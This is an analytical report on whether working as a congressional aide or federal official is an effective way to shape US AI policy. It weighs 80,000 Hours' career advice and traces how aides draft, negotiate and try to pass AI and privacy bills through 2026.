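# Working in Congress or the civil service to influence AI policy: how strong the case is

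## The jobs and the argument for taking them

Congressional staff and federal officials do most of the daily work of the United States government. Staff in Congress research issues, draft bills, prepare hearings and advise the 535 senators and representatives on how to vote. Officials in departments and agencies carry out the laws Congress passes and write the detailed rules those laws call for. Both groups now work on artificial intelligence. Some career advisers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe recommend these jobs to people who share that fear. The fullest case for taking them appears in a series of guides from 80,000 Hours, including *Working in US AI policy* (2019). 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their careers. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others.

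How well the advice holds up depends a good deal on the job. In Congress, for example, someone who drafts bills for a Senate committee can usually influence policy more than someone who opens the mail for a first-term representative.

### Posts in Congress

Most congressional staff work for a single member, in a personal office. In *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, Petersen (2023) counted 6,680 personal office staff in the House in 2023, or about 15 per member. Roughly eight of the 15 work in Washington and the rest in the member's home district, where they mostly help constituents. Senators have larger offices. In *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, Petersen and Wolanin (2023) counted 4,162 personal office staff in 2022, or about 42 per senator, 25 of them in Washington. Both counts rely on telephone directories, so they are approximate.

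There are far fewer committee staff, with 1,170 in the House and 1,194 in the Senate by the same counts. They work under a committee's chair or its senior minority member, specialize in the committee's subjects, and spend little or no time on constituents. Nearly every bill has to get through a committee, whose members can amend it, send it on or let it die, so committee staff are usually more directly involved in the wording of laws than personal-office staff are. The House has cut its committee staff by 38 percent since 1977, while staffing in members' own offices has barely changed. Petersen suggests that this may reflect a shift from collective work, such as legislation and oversight, towards members' individual work, such as constituent service.

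A third group, fewer than 200 people in each chamber, works for party leaders such as the Speaker of the House. *Congressional staffing*, an undated career review by 80,000 Hours, says these posts could be powerful but that the organization knows little about them.

Authorizing committees write the laws that set out what agencies may and must do, and appropriations committees decide how much money agencies and programs get. A law written by an authorizing committee could create an AI testing program in the Commerce Department, but the program would have nothing to spend until the appropriators funded it. Several authorizing committees have jurisdiction over AI, including Commerce and Judiciary in the Senate, Energy and Commerce and Science in the House, and Armed Services in both. None has a large staff for the number of subjects it covers, of which AI is only one. Senate Commerce had 71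 staff in 2022, and House Energy and Commerce had 88 in 2023.

A staffer's influence also depends on which party the office belongs to. The majority party in each chamber supplies the committee chairs and decides which bills come up for a vote. Minority staff have less chance to move a bill, but they can still work on bipartisan measures and prepare for when their party wins a majority. Since 1977, the Senate has guaranteed the minority at least a third of each standing committee's staff money.

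### The ladder in Congress

People usually start as interns. *Congressional internships why and how to apply* lists the typical tasks as staffing the front desk, giving tours, handling constituents' calls and letters, doing some research, attending some hearings and writing the occasional memo. One former intern told 80,000 Hours that he spent much of 2004 and 2005 opening the mail, to keep more important people from being exposed if a letter contained anthrax.

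The best description of staff jobs in members' offices comes from the offices' own job advertisements. *Congressional Staff* (2025), by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, draws on 1,377 advertisements that members placed between about December 2014 and February 2025. In the lowest posts, staff greet visitors, answer phones and arrange Capitol tours. A legislative correspondent drafts replies to constituents' letters and tracks bills, and offices generally treat the post as entry-level. A legislative assistant handles a set of policy subjects in a member's personal office, drafting bills and amendments, writing memos and floor statements, and meeting advocates. Offices assign that aide one to nine subjects and typically ask for no more than two years' experience on Capitol Hill. The legislative director runs the legislative team. In the Senate that means managing 12 to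 18 people, and offices want three to eight years' experience on the Hill.

These are tendencies, since every member sets the terms of employment in his or her own office and titles vary. Many offices also promote from within or hire by word of mouth, so the Congressional Research Service cannot tell whether the advertisements are representative. But the career ladder is plainly short, which *Congressional Staff* (Petersen, 2010) notes as one way congressional careers differ from other professions. 80,000 Hours' guide *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025) estimates that a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years, often with no degree beyond a bachelor's. Some then move to a committee as a "professional staff member" or counsel. Others join a committee directly after graduate school or some years in industry, a think tank or an agency.

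### Posts in the agencies

Most executive branch staff are career civil servants, whom agencies hire on merit and who stay when the administration changes. The administration also chooses about 4,000 political appointees, who normally leave when it does. Appointees set direction and nearly always belong to the president's party, while career staff do the rest of the work. The law requires career hiring to be nonpartisan, although some analysts argue that recent Trump administration policies have brought political vetting into it.

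Most white-collar civil servants are paid on the General Schedule, a scale of fifteen grades. A new college graduate typically enters at grade 5 or 7 and someone with a master's degree at grade 9, while managers are mostly in the top grades. Above the scale is the Senior Executive Service, some 7,000 posts that link political appointees to the rest of the civil service. In this report, "junior staff" means officials below the managerial grades and, in Congress, anyone from intern to legislative assistant. One more senior job, listed on the Effective Altruism job board in 2026, was at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and rules. It pays $169,279 a year to lead the team that develops AI policy for agencies across the government.

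The agencies that most affect AI include the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Commerce controls exports of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. Defense buys and deploys military AI, and the FTC pursues companies over deceptive claims and misuse of data. The White House offices that coordinate these agencies have only about 2,000 staff, and few people start their careers there.

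### The chain of claims

For Congress, 80,000 Hours argues in four steps: government matters to the world's worst problems, staff shape what Congress does, Congress shapes what government does, and someone who cares about impact can do more good than the typical staffer. Its guides to AI policy extend the case to agencies and to later jobs. Spelled out for a junior person who is worried about AI, the whole argument needs six claims:

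1. Congress and the agencies have power over how companies develop and use AI.
2. Staff, as well as the members and appointees above them, shape how the government uses that power.
3. A junior person has a share in that influence.
4. The person can turn the share towards AI.
5. The next-best candidate for the post would not have done the same.
6. The job builds career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that make later jobs more influential.

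Direct influence requires all of the first five. A trusted aide in an office that never works on AI has no effect on AI policy, and an aide makes no difference by drafting a clause that a replacement would have drafted too. Career capital is separate, because a job with no direct effect on AI policy can still lead to one that has an effect.

The claim about government power is the easiest to defend. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* points out that Washington has jurisdiction over the most prominent AI companies and important parts of the chip supply chain. Congress sets a budget of roughly $6 trillion, and only Congress can create or abolish an agency. 80,000 Hours also qualifies the claim. Bills rarely pass on their own, so most measures have to be added to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes almost every year, such as the defense authorization. In recent decades, more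 and more policy has also come from the executive branch. The 2019 article, as revised in July 2023, even recommends a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, arguing that the companies will matter more to AI in the near term. 80,000 Hours' newest review, written as the 2026 midterm elections approached, doesn't make this comparison.

### What the claims about staff rest on

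The evidence on staff influence is much weaker. For its review of congressional staffing, 80,000 Hours interviewed four people: a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees, one of whom had been a staffer. It also used several books and articles and a few academic studies. It warns that there "isn't much evidence" on the role of staff in legislation and that its conclusions could change.

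The 80,000 Hours review cites Senator Edward Kennedy's remark that staff do 95 percent of the "nitty-gritty work" of drafting and negotiating bills. But staff could do that much of the work with very little independent influence if the senator decides what a bill is for and they faithfully carry out those wishes. Sara Hagedorn's 2015 doctoral dissertation, another of the review's main sources, is more relevant. Hagedorn interviewed staff in personal offices and concluded that even the most junior help to develop ideas and present them to the member. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a note that the study counted influence of any size on any policy, left out committee staff, and relied on staffers' own accounts, which may overstate their influence.

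Individual cases are vivid but harder to interpret than they seem. Julie Chon spent six years in finance before joining the staff of the Senate Banking Committee, where she worked on the response to the 2008 financial crisis. She found two outside experts who argued to senators and staff for strict regulation of derivatives, and the first version of the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act had a strong section on derivatives. But the journalist Robert Kaiser, whose book is the source for the story, also reports that Chon had discovered an emerging international consensus for such regulation, so the section might well have gone in without her. Tim Westmoreland, an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, is a better example. In 1981 he heard from scientists at the Centers for Disease Control about a strange pneumonia among gay men in Los Angeles, and in April 1982 he put together the first congressional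 hearing on what became known as AIDS. There were perhaps 200 cases at the time, and few other people in Congress were probably in a position to notice them.

Neither held an entry-level job, and both stories come from books about laws that eventually passed. Such books leave out the aides who brought in good experts for bills that failed.

The review's remaining argument is indirect. Lobbyists who once worked for a senator lose about a quarter of their revenue, on average, when that senator leaves office, so clients must be paying for the relationship. 80,000 Hours infers that people who still work for the senator have at least as much influence. This is plausible for a senior aide whose calls the senator takes, but the lobbying data is only weak evidence that a legislative correspondent has such influence.

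The argument for agency jobs has a similar basis. When 80,000 Hours announced the AI policy article in 2019, it said it had spoken with three senior government officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and an unstated number of outside advisers, AI researchers and people at foundations and nonprofits. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees could name a time when they had made a large difference, though 80,000 Hours had no way to check their stories. The employees said they had more often stopped an unintentionally harmful policy than started a good one. If that is right, much of the good that officials do does not show up in any law or program, and attempts to measure it will underestimate it.

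The same article divides the government's discretionary budget by the number of people at each level, which gives $700,000 a year for each federal employee and $142 million for each appointee or senior executive. Those figures imply a budget of about $1.7 trillion, but the text beside them gives $1.2 trillion. 80,000 Hours treats the results as upper bounds and guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people. The results are therefore close to worthless as evidence about a first job.

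### Whether a junior person can use the share, and whether it matters who does

The 2026 review claims that "even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference" because decision-makers often defer to experts, such as agency employees and congressional staff. This argument applies well to a junior person who arrives with expertise, such as an engineer who joins a senator's office after some years in machine learning, but not much to a 22-year-old staff assistant. The older staffing review warns that entry-level jobs usually involve a year or so of administration and constituents' mail, with little responsibility or direct effect on policy.

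Congressional staff also have limited control over what they work on. The office assigns legislative assistants their subjects, and 80,000 Hours concedes that "mile-wide" portfolios make it hard to concentrate on the issue they care about most. Staff also have to work within limits set by the member, and sometimes on policies they think are bad. Choosing the right member or committee can ease these problems, but offices hire largely through personal networks, so beginners often take the job they can get.

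80,000 Hours gives reasons to expect a recruit to achieve more than the next-best candidate would, but no measurement of the difference. The recruit might have specialist knowledge, a habit of following evidence, or more concern for the long-term effects of policy. Officials have told 80,000 Hours that they struggle to find people who understand AI, and speakers at every national security and technology conference its staff attended complained of the same shortage. A technically trained recruit may therefore fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone who knows much less. 80,000 Hours says it does not know how far concern about AI risk alone would lead a recruit to make better decisions than a typical talented official.

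In the best case described in the review of congressional staffing, one appropriations staffer moves $100 million or more, but all the doubts above apply to that figure. According to the AI policy article, the person also has to be in the right place at the right time and judge correctly what to do, and the problem has to be hard enough to need help but easy enough to solve. Since this combination seems unlikely, 80,000 Hours thinks the median person on this path will have little social impact. It recommends the path anyway because it believes the rare successes could be large enough to make the average impact high. A reader who finds this reasoning unconvincing, or who would be miserable in a career that probably achieves little, has good reason to rule out the path.

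### Career capital and policy windows

Much of the case for a junior post therefore depends on the career it leads to. 80,000 Hours suggests judging a first job by whom a person will meet, what they will learn about how policy is made, which skills they will practice and how strong a credential they will gain. By these criteria, a congressional internship unrelated to AI may be better than an AI job that offers no contacts. George Tenet started as a legislative assistant and later ran the CIA. Pete Rouse was chief of staff to the Senate majority leader before he became a senior adviser in the Obama White House.

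Few congressional staffers go on to win a seat in Congress. The staffing review calculates that a random former staffer has about a 1 in 330 chance of ever doing so, although 102 of the 535 members of the 114th Congress (2015 to 2017) had once been staffers. Staff in Congress nearly always work for one party and seldom switch, so a first job can also rule out appointments under the other party's presidents.

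Policy windows are the other reason to enter government early. A policy window is a period, often short, when an event puts an issue on the agenda and suddenly makes new policies possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and new meat-safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* in 1906. When COVID-19 arrived, officials turned almost immediately to people who had worked on biosecurity for years. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should have the knowledge and contacts before a window opens, because someone who takes up the issue only then may be too late.

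The value of any one post varies over time because chances to change policy come in brief windows. An aide might do nothing important on AI for three years and then, in the few weeks after an accident, draft the language that everybody uses. Nobody can predict which office that aide will be in, so the advisers favor contacts and skills that are useful across jobs.

Building career capital takes years, but many of the people this advice is meant for think the most important decisions about AI are only a few years off. 80,000 Hours tells anyone who expects them within three to five years to move into AI work sooner, to prefer a short master's degree to a doctorate, and to consider Congress because people rise quickly there. It still recommends some investment in career capital for everyone except those who are confident that AI able to match people at most work will probably exist by 2027 or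 earlier. How much to invest depends on forecasts of AI progress, so two people who agree about how Washington works could reasonably disagree about it.

### How the advice has changed since 2019

80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a more general guide that preceded its advice for Americans, called the subject just as important as technical research on AI safety and relatively more neglected. The 2019 article also argued that hardly anyone in government with relevant expertise was working on advanced AI, so each additional person could matter a great deal. It estimated that hundreds of people were needed. The version now online reasons that at least 20 senior offices would probably deal with advanced AI and that a typical entrant has about a 10 percent chance of reaching a senior post, so 200 people should start.

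AI drew public attention in late 2022 and 2023. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* connects this with the release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The July 2023 revision of the 2019 article took account of the attention and suggested that it might now be worth building career capital in AI or emerging technology directly. 80,000 Hours was also more cautious in the revision, changing "a chance" that the path would lead to little social impact to "a significant chance" and writing that there was only "potentially" room for hundreds of people.

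In its November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours assumes that readers want to work on AI policy and discusses where they should do it. All else equal, it ranks Senate offices above House offices, committees above personal offices and the majority above the minority, but it says an office's culture can matter as much as any of these factors.

Since at least 2023, 80,000 Hours has warned readers off entry-level jobs in the executive branch because promotion from the bottom is so slow. It recommends getting a law degree or a relevant master's and entering at a higher level. The 2026 review repeats the warning for low-level civil service posts, except for people who bring plenty of career capital from elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the review's claim that people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference, because slow promotion would matter less if junior agency officials often did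 so. The two statements are consistent if the claim is mainly about congressional aides and experts who join an agency in mid-career. For a recent graduate, then, the recommendation amounts to working in Congress first and in an agency later.

The bigger change is that recruits are largely no longer needed to draw attention to AI. When few people in Washington thought about advanced AI, an aide could make a difference just by getting it noticed, much as Westmoreland did with AIDS. But in June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, and in September California passed a law on frontier AI companies. By December the White House had issued an executive order to weaken state rules. In a poll that the 2026 review cites, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. An office with an interest in technology will now have somebody working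 on AI whoever it hires, so a particular person has to make a difference through the content of their work.

80,000 Hours expects that most of its readers' colleagues will not see AI safety as a priority, so there is still some need to draw attention to catastrophic risk. But its main argument in 2026 is about the quality of AI policy. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, with broad public support, yet deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. 80,000 Hours fears that AI rules will likewise address the obvious danger and miss the next one. It argues that putting a policy into practice, which includes getting details right, working across agencies and drafting language that survives, is often a bigger bottleneck than having the idea.

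This strengthens the case for specialists and weakens it for recruits who have only good intentions. It also makes mistakes more harmful. An aide who got AI onto a hearing schedule in 2019 could do only limited damage, but one who helps write a binding rule can give false reassurance, tie AI safety to one political camp, or block a technology that would have done a lot of good, and a bad law is much harder to reverse than a bad report. 80,000 Hours lists all of these among the risks of the path, and warns that even people who help enact a policy may struggle to tell whether it did any good.

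## How a legislative aide works on an AI bill

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Congress considered in 2022, shows that a technology bill can clear committee easily and still stall. The bill would have limited the personal data that companies could collect. Its AI provision would have required companies holding large amounts of data to assess the harm their algorithms might do and send the assessments to the FTC. A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), but the full House never voted on it. Four years later, a House panel was still hearing witnesses on a new privacy draft, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

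Anna Lenhart followed the privacy bill as an aide in a representative's personal office. She had been a data scientist at IBM before joining the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee on a fellowship in 2020. She then spent two years advising Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handled the bill. Much of what follows comes from Lenhart's account in Hendrix's *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer* (2023). As a senior technology policy adviser, she had more standing than most legislative assistants, so a junior aide can expect less freedom.

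### Choosing an issue and persuading the member

Many AI assignments start with almost no direction. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says aides keep telling him "my boss wants to do something on AI" and have no further instructions. That leaves the aide some choice of topic, which could be chip exports, children's chatbots or tests for dangerous models. A busy member may well take up whichever one the aide has worked out properly.

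The member's committee seats narrow the choice, because members have far more say over bills that go to their own committees. Trahan had just joined Energy and Commerce and had no technology portfolio, so Lenhart could build one, which an aide who inherits a member's settled positions can't do.

The aide then has to persuade the member, usually with a memo of a page or two. It sets out the problem, what a bill would do about it, who would support and oppose it, and what the aide recommends. The legislative director or the chief of staff can stop the memo before the member reads it, and the member can say no. Lenhart found technology hard to sell at this stage because it was not what she calls a "kitchen table" issue, like the health care and inflation that constituents phoned about. She and her colleagues got 17 environmental groups to endorse one of Trahan's bills on social media companies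 by arguing that the platforms let oil companies target advertisements and amplified extreme views on climate change. Ideas rejected at this stage leave no public record, so nobody outside the office can count them.

Legislative aides work fast. *You have 48 hours to become a tech expert* (Roll Call, 2019), by a former aide to a member of the House Judiciary Committee, describes needing to be an expert on a narrow point of patent policy on a Tuesday and on the main federal antitrust law by Thursday. House offices typically have one staffer per committee assignment, and that person also drafts amendments and recommends how the member should vote. Two days is too little time to become an expert, so aides rely on people who already are. Current and former staffers, and others who deal with them, told Harvard's Belfer Center that the Congressional Research Service compiles research on a topic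 quickly, and that executive branch staff are the technical experts Congress often consults before it drafts a bill.

### Turning the idea into legal text

Aides rarely write the final legal wording alone. Each chamber has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for any member who asks. The House office had about 50 attorneys in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*, and the law requires them to be impartial about policy and to treat the member's office as a client. The Senate office asks staff to state the problem and the policy as clearly and completely as possible, according to its guide *Requesting Assistance*.

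An aide influences the text mostly through that statement. Suppose the member wants AI companies to report serious incidents. The aide has to tell the attorney which companies the duty covers, and whether to define them by computing power, revenue or number of users. The bill also needs a definition of an incident, a deadline, an agency to receive the reports and a penalty for companies that don't report. The member will care about one or two of these points and may never hear about the rest. A threshold could exempt a dangerous model if it is too high, or overwhelm the agency with trivial reports if it is too low. Knowing how AI systems work is most useful in this part of the job.

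Agency lawyers also give congressional staff drafting advice, whatever the administration thinks of the bill, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. An aide who wants to give CAISI a new duty can therefore ask the Commerce Department whether the wording would work, even if the White House opposes the idea.

*Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) credits committee staff with leading the drafting of the privacy bill. The staff had published an earlier bipartisan draft that left two disputed parts in brackets with no text, as Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Unveil Landmark Bipartisan Privacy Proposal* explains. One was whether the federal law would override state privacy laws (preemption), and the other was whether individuals could sue companies that broke the federal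 law. The staff could agree on much of the bill themselves, but they left these two questions to the members.

The text kept changing after the members' compromise appeared in June 2022. IAPP's *House subcommittee advances American Data Privacy and Protection Act* reports that by the time the sponsors formally introduced the bill later that month, they had strengthened the duty to assess algorithms and cut back the categories of sensitive data. The version the full committee approved in July would have overridden most state privacy laws but preserved sixteen categories of state law. It would have let people sue starting two years after enactment. During such weeks, an aide to any member of the committee can send suggested edits, and committee staff decide which ones to put to the chair.

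The bill's 2024 successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, had the same division of labor. Duball's *A window into proposed APRA from lead US Senate drafter* identifies the lead Senate drafter as Shannon Smith, who was senior counsel to the Commerce Committee, a position several promotions above legislative assistant.

### Finding cosponsors

Any member can introduce a bill on any day the chamber is sitting, so introduction is weak evidence that a bill will pass. Many bills are "messaging bills", which members introduce to show where they stand, without expecting them to pass. An aide may spend three months on a bill that the office wanted only for a press release.

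The first sign that a bill might pass is a cosponsor from the other party, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and neither party usually has that many senators. Aides do most of the work of finding cosponsors by circulating letters to other offices, calling their counterparts and asking outside groups for endorsements. The aide decides whom to approach and in what order, though the member often has to make the final request in person. A serious partner will want changes to the text.

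When Lenhart sought help with a bill to give researchers access to social media data, many of the public interest groups she called had never thought about the question. She didn't expect such new ideas to pass quickly, and she considers it progress that more groups now work on them. She may be right, but that is hard to check, and an aide could say the same of almost any bill that failed.

The privacy bill had about the best sponsors a House bill can have: the chair and senior minority member of the full committee, and their counterparts on the subcommittee (Hunton, *House Subcommittee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation*). Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, supported the draft too. Staff and lobbyists called it the "three corners" bill because three of the four leaders of the two committees backed it. It was clear by June that trouble would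 come from the fourth, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired Senate Commerce. She had her own privacy bill and said this one had "major enforcement holes".

### Getting through committee

A committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. Most bills get neither and sit with the committee, with no announcement that they have failed, until they lapse at the end of the two-year Congress.

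Committee staff choose the witnesses for a hearing and brief the members, while personal-office aides write their own member's questions. At the privacy bill's hearing in June 2022, according to notes by the Tiber Creek Group (2022), a Washington consultancy, Representative Yvette Clarke asked why outside auditors should examine algorithms when companies had their own auditors. A witness replied that independent auditors could help ensure that businesses complied. An exchange like that takes a minute or two, but it puts an argument on the record that an aide who wants a stronger provision can quote to committee staff the next day.

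The subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on June 23, and the full committee approved it on July 20. The only two votes against came from Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán, both California Democrats (Hendrix, 2022, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee*). The bill would have overridden California's strong privacy law. An attempt to exempt California's laws during the markup failed (IAPP, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*).

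Markups are also where an overloaded aide is most likely to miss something. In 2024 the same committee released a new version of the successor bill 36 hours before the subcommittee's session, according to IAPP's *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act clears US House subcommittee*. In that time, each member's aide had to find what had changed, decide whether it mattered and recommend a vote. Lobbyists also tend to turn up at this point, and Lenhart says aides who cover many subjects don't always have time to check what lobbyists tell them.

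### Getting a vote, or a ride on another bill

A bill that clears committee still needs the chamber's leaders to schedule a vote. In August 2022, 48 public interest groups wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi asking her to move the privacy bill. She never brought it to the floor, and it lapsed at the end of the year. A supportive member's aide can draft letters, collect signatures and keep the groups talking to one another, but has no direct way to get a bill onto the Speaker's calendar.

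AI bills met the same obstacle in 2026. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had a joint AI bill and were pressing their leaders for a vote (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills in the Senate, none of which had a timetable.

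Lenhart thinks a technology law needs several things at the same time: finished text, committed members in the right posts, agreement among party leaders, a push from the White House and an event that puts pressure on Congress to act. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, but Congress had no well-tested privacy bill ready to pass. When a whistleblower leaked Facebook's internal documents in 2021, nobody had yet written the more ambitious transparency bills. On this view, an aide who drafts a bill with no immediate chance of passing is preparing for the next opportunity, and so has a reason to get the details right. The theory is hard to test, and it comes from someone who spent two years drafting such bills.

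Aides who can't get a vote look for a must-pass bill to carry their text. Trahan and another House Democrat, David Cicilline, got an amendment into the House's version of the 2022 defense authorization. It directed the State Department to start working on agreements with other countries that would let researchers study social media across borders. Part of an aide's skill here is finding a connection to the larger bill. A social media provision has little to do with defense, but an instruction to diplomats can count as foreign policy. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments get a vote, and the leaders of the two Armed Services committees settle the final text with the Senate, dropping many House provisions. Lenhart was still arguing for the idea in February 2023, after she had left Congress.

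The 2025 attempt to stop states regulating AI was part of the budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, such a bill can't carry provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A ban on state laws looked vulnerable under this rule, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it as a condition that states had to meet to receive certain federal broadband funds. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes the rewrite but does not name the staff behind it. The drafting was clever, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the provision out.

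The text of a small bill can also end up in a larger one. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, includes text from several earlier bipartisan bills. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), one of them was a longstanding proposal to give CAISI a basis in law. The aides who first wrote those provisions may have left their jobs years ago.

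### Report language and funding

Some of a junior aide's most useful work is on the reports that accompany spending bills, rather than on the member's own bills. An appropriations committee publishes a report with instructions to agencies when it sends a spending bill to the floor. A report might direct CAISI to explain within 180 days how it chooses which models to test. These instructions mostly aren't legally binding, but an agency that ignores them has to ask the same committee for money the next year.

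Each spring, members' offices send the appropriations subcommittees their requests for funding and report language. An aide can write a request in an afternoon, and it needs no cosponsor from the other party. The member has to approve it, and then the subcommittee's staff and chair decide whether to use it. If they turn it down, it doesn't appear in the published report. They may also soften it, so that the committee "encourages" an agency to act where the aide had written "directs".

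Perhaps the clearest result in Lenhart's account came from funding. Congress gave the FTC more money, which she says is partly why the agency could start hiring technologists, though she does not claim credit for the increase. She also thinks funding can achieve less in technology policy than in climate policy, where Congress could pass a major law in 2022 with 50 senators because it relied on spending. Restricting what companies do requires new rules, which need 60 votes in the Senate.

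### Who handles AI in Congress

Nearly all aides who work on AI also cover other subjects. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) found that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Technical knowledge mostly comes from committee staff, who brief the committee's members, and personal aides then adapt the briefings to their own member's priorities. The majority party hires most committee staff, so Democrats will choose most of them from January 2027.

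Moran, a Texas Republican, announced in October 2026 that he would hire an AI fellow for his personal office for the Congress starting in January, to work alongside the legislative aide who already covers AI. Moran needs the help more than most members interested in AI. He sits on Ways and Means, which writes tax law, on Ethics, and on a select committee on China that has technology staff but cannot send bills to the floor. In June he introduced a bill that would require frontier AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July he cosponsored another that would require them to be able to shut their models down. He has also cosponsored three export control bills that could go into the defense authorization. One dedicated person could make a visible difference to an agenda like that, and Irwin reports that other offices may follow.

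Most offices will still depend on the committees. House committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995, after Republicans under Newt Gingrich won the House on a promise to cut committee staff by a third. Neither party has reversed the cut, and the number was 1,170 in 2023. Lenhart, who wants Congress to rebuild these staffs, argues that the cut moved power from committees to the Speaker's office and led committees to produce narrower bills and shallower investigations.

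Her best evidence is the antitrust investigation she worked on in 2020. Over 16 months the subcommittee collected almost 1.3 million documents from Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook and others, and interviewed more than 240 people. The four chief executives who testified had to answer questions based on their own companies' records. But the main bills that came out of the investigation failed too. So more committee staff would probably give Congress better information and drafts, but wouldn't guarantee more laws.

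In the same period, Congress lost its in-house source of technical advice. The Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972 and overseen by a board of twelve legislators balanced between the parties, had written some 750 reports when Gingrich's majority closed it in 1995. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that lawmakers lost a good source of information other than the industry itself. Senior staff seem to want better advice than they get. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of them called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a technology team to do some of the old office's work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than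 100.

Members have tried several times to bring the office back. The California Democrat Mark Takano introduced the latest bill in late October 2026 with three other Democrats and Obernolte. It would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, notes that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year. The bill doesn't specify a budget. The most recent request was for $6 million, while Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. Even a well-funded office that took two weeks to answer wouldn't help an aide who has 36 hours to read a new draft.

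AI tools may help more with that problem. Since 2022, House staff have had software that compares versions of a bill and shows how the bill would change existing law. The House let staff try ChatGPT in 2023 under tight restrictions, but banned Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024 over fears about data security. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that members' offices would get Copilot. It is unclear how much aides rely on such tools to draft bills.

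Language models are most likely to affect the most junior staff. They can most easily summarize bills, sort constituents' letters and write first drafts of memos, which is also the work through which interns and legislative correspondents learn the job and get noticed. An office could use the time saved to give beginners more policy work, or it could employ fewer of them. A legislative assistant who covers nine subjects benefits more clearly, provided the aide can tell when a summary is wrong. Finding out what another member will accept in exchange for a vote still depends on phone calls and trust.

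### The bills under way in December 2026

An aide who covers AI now has a lot of serious legislative text to work on. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Each would have advanced models evaluated and give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
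|---|---|---|---|
| Leading backers | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Models must meet government safety standards |

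The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

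The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly a bipartisan bill can lose one party's sponsors. Its first version came out of the Great American AI Act. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, getting from that draft to an introduced bill took seven weeks, which is very fast for Congress. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally signed on to Trahan's revised version, though she has said they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, and it has just one.

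Supporters of these bills disagree about preemption, as supporters of the privacy bill did. The June draft could have overridden several state laws on AI developers. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which suits the states that have them but not the many companies that want a federal law to override state laws. Whoever negotiates a final version will have to settle the question again.

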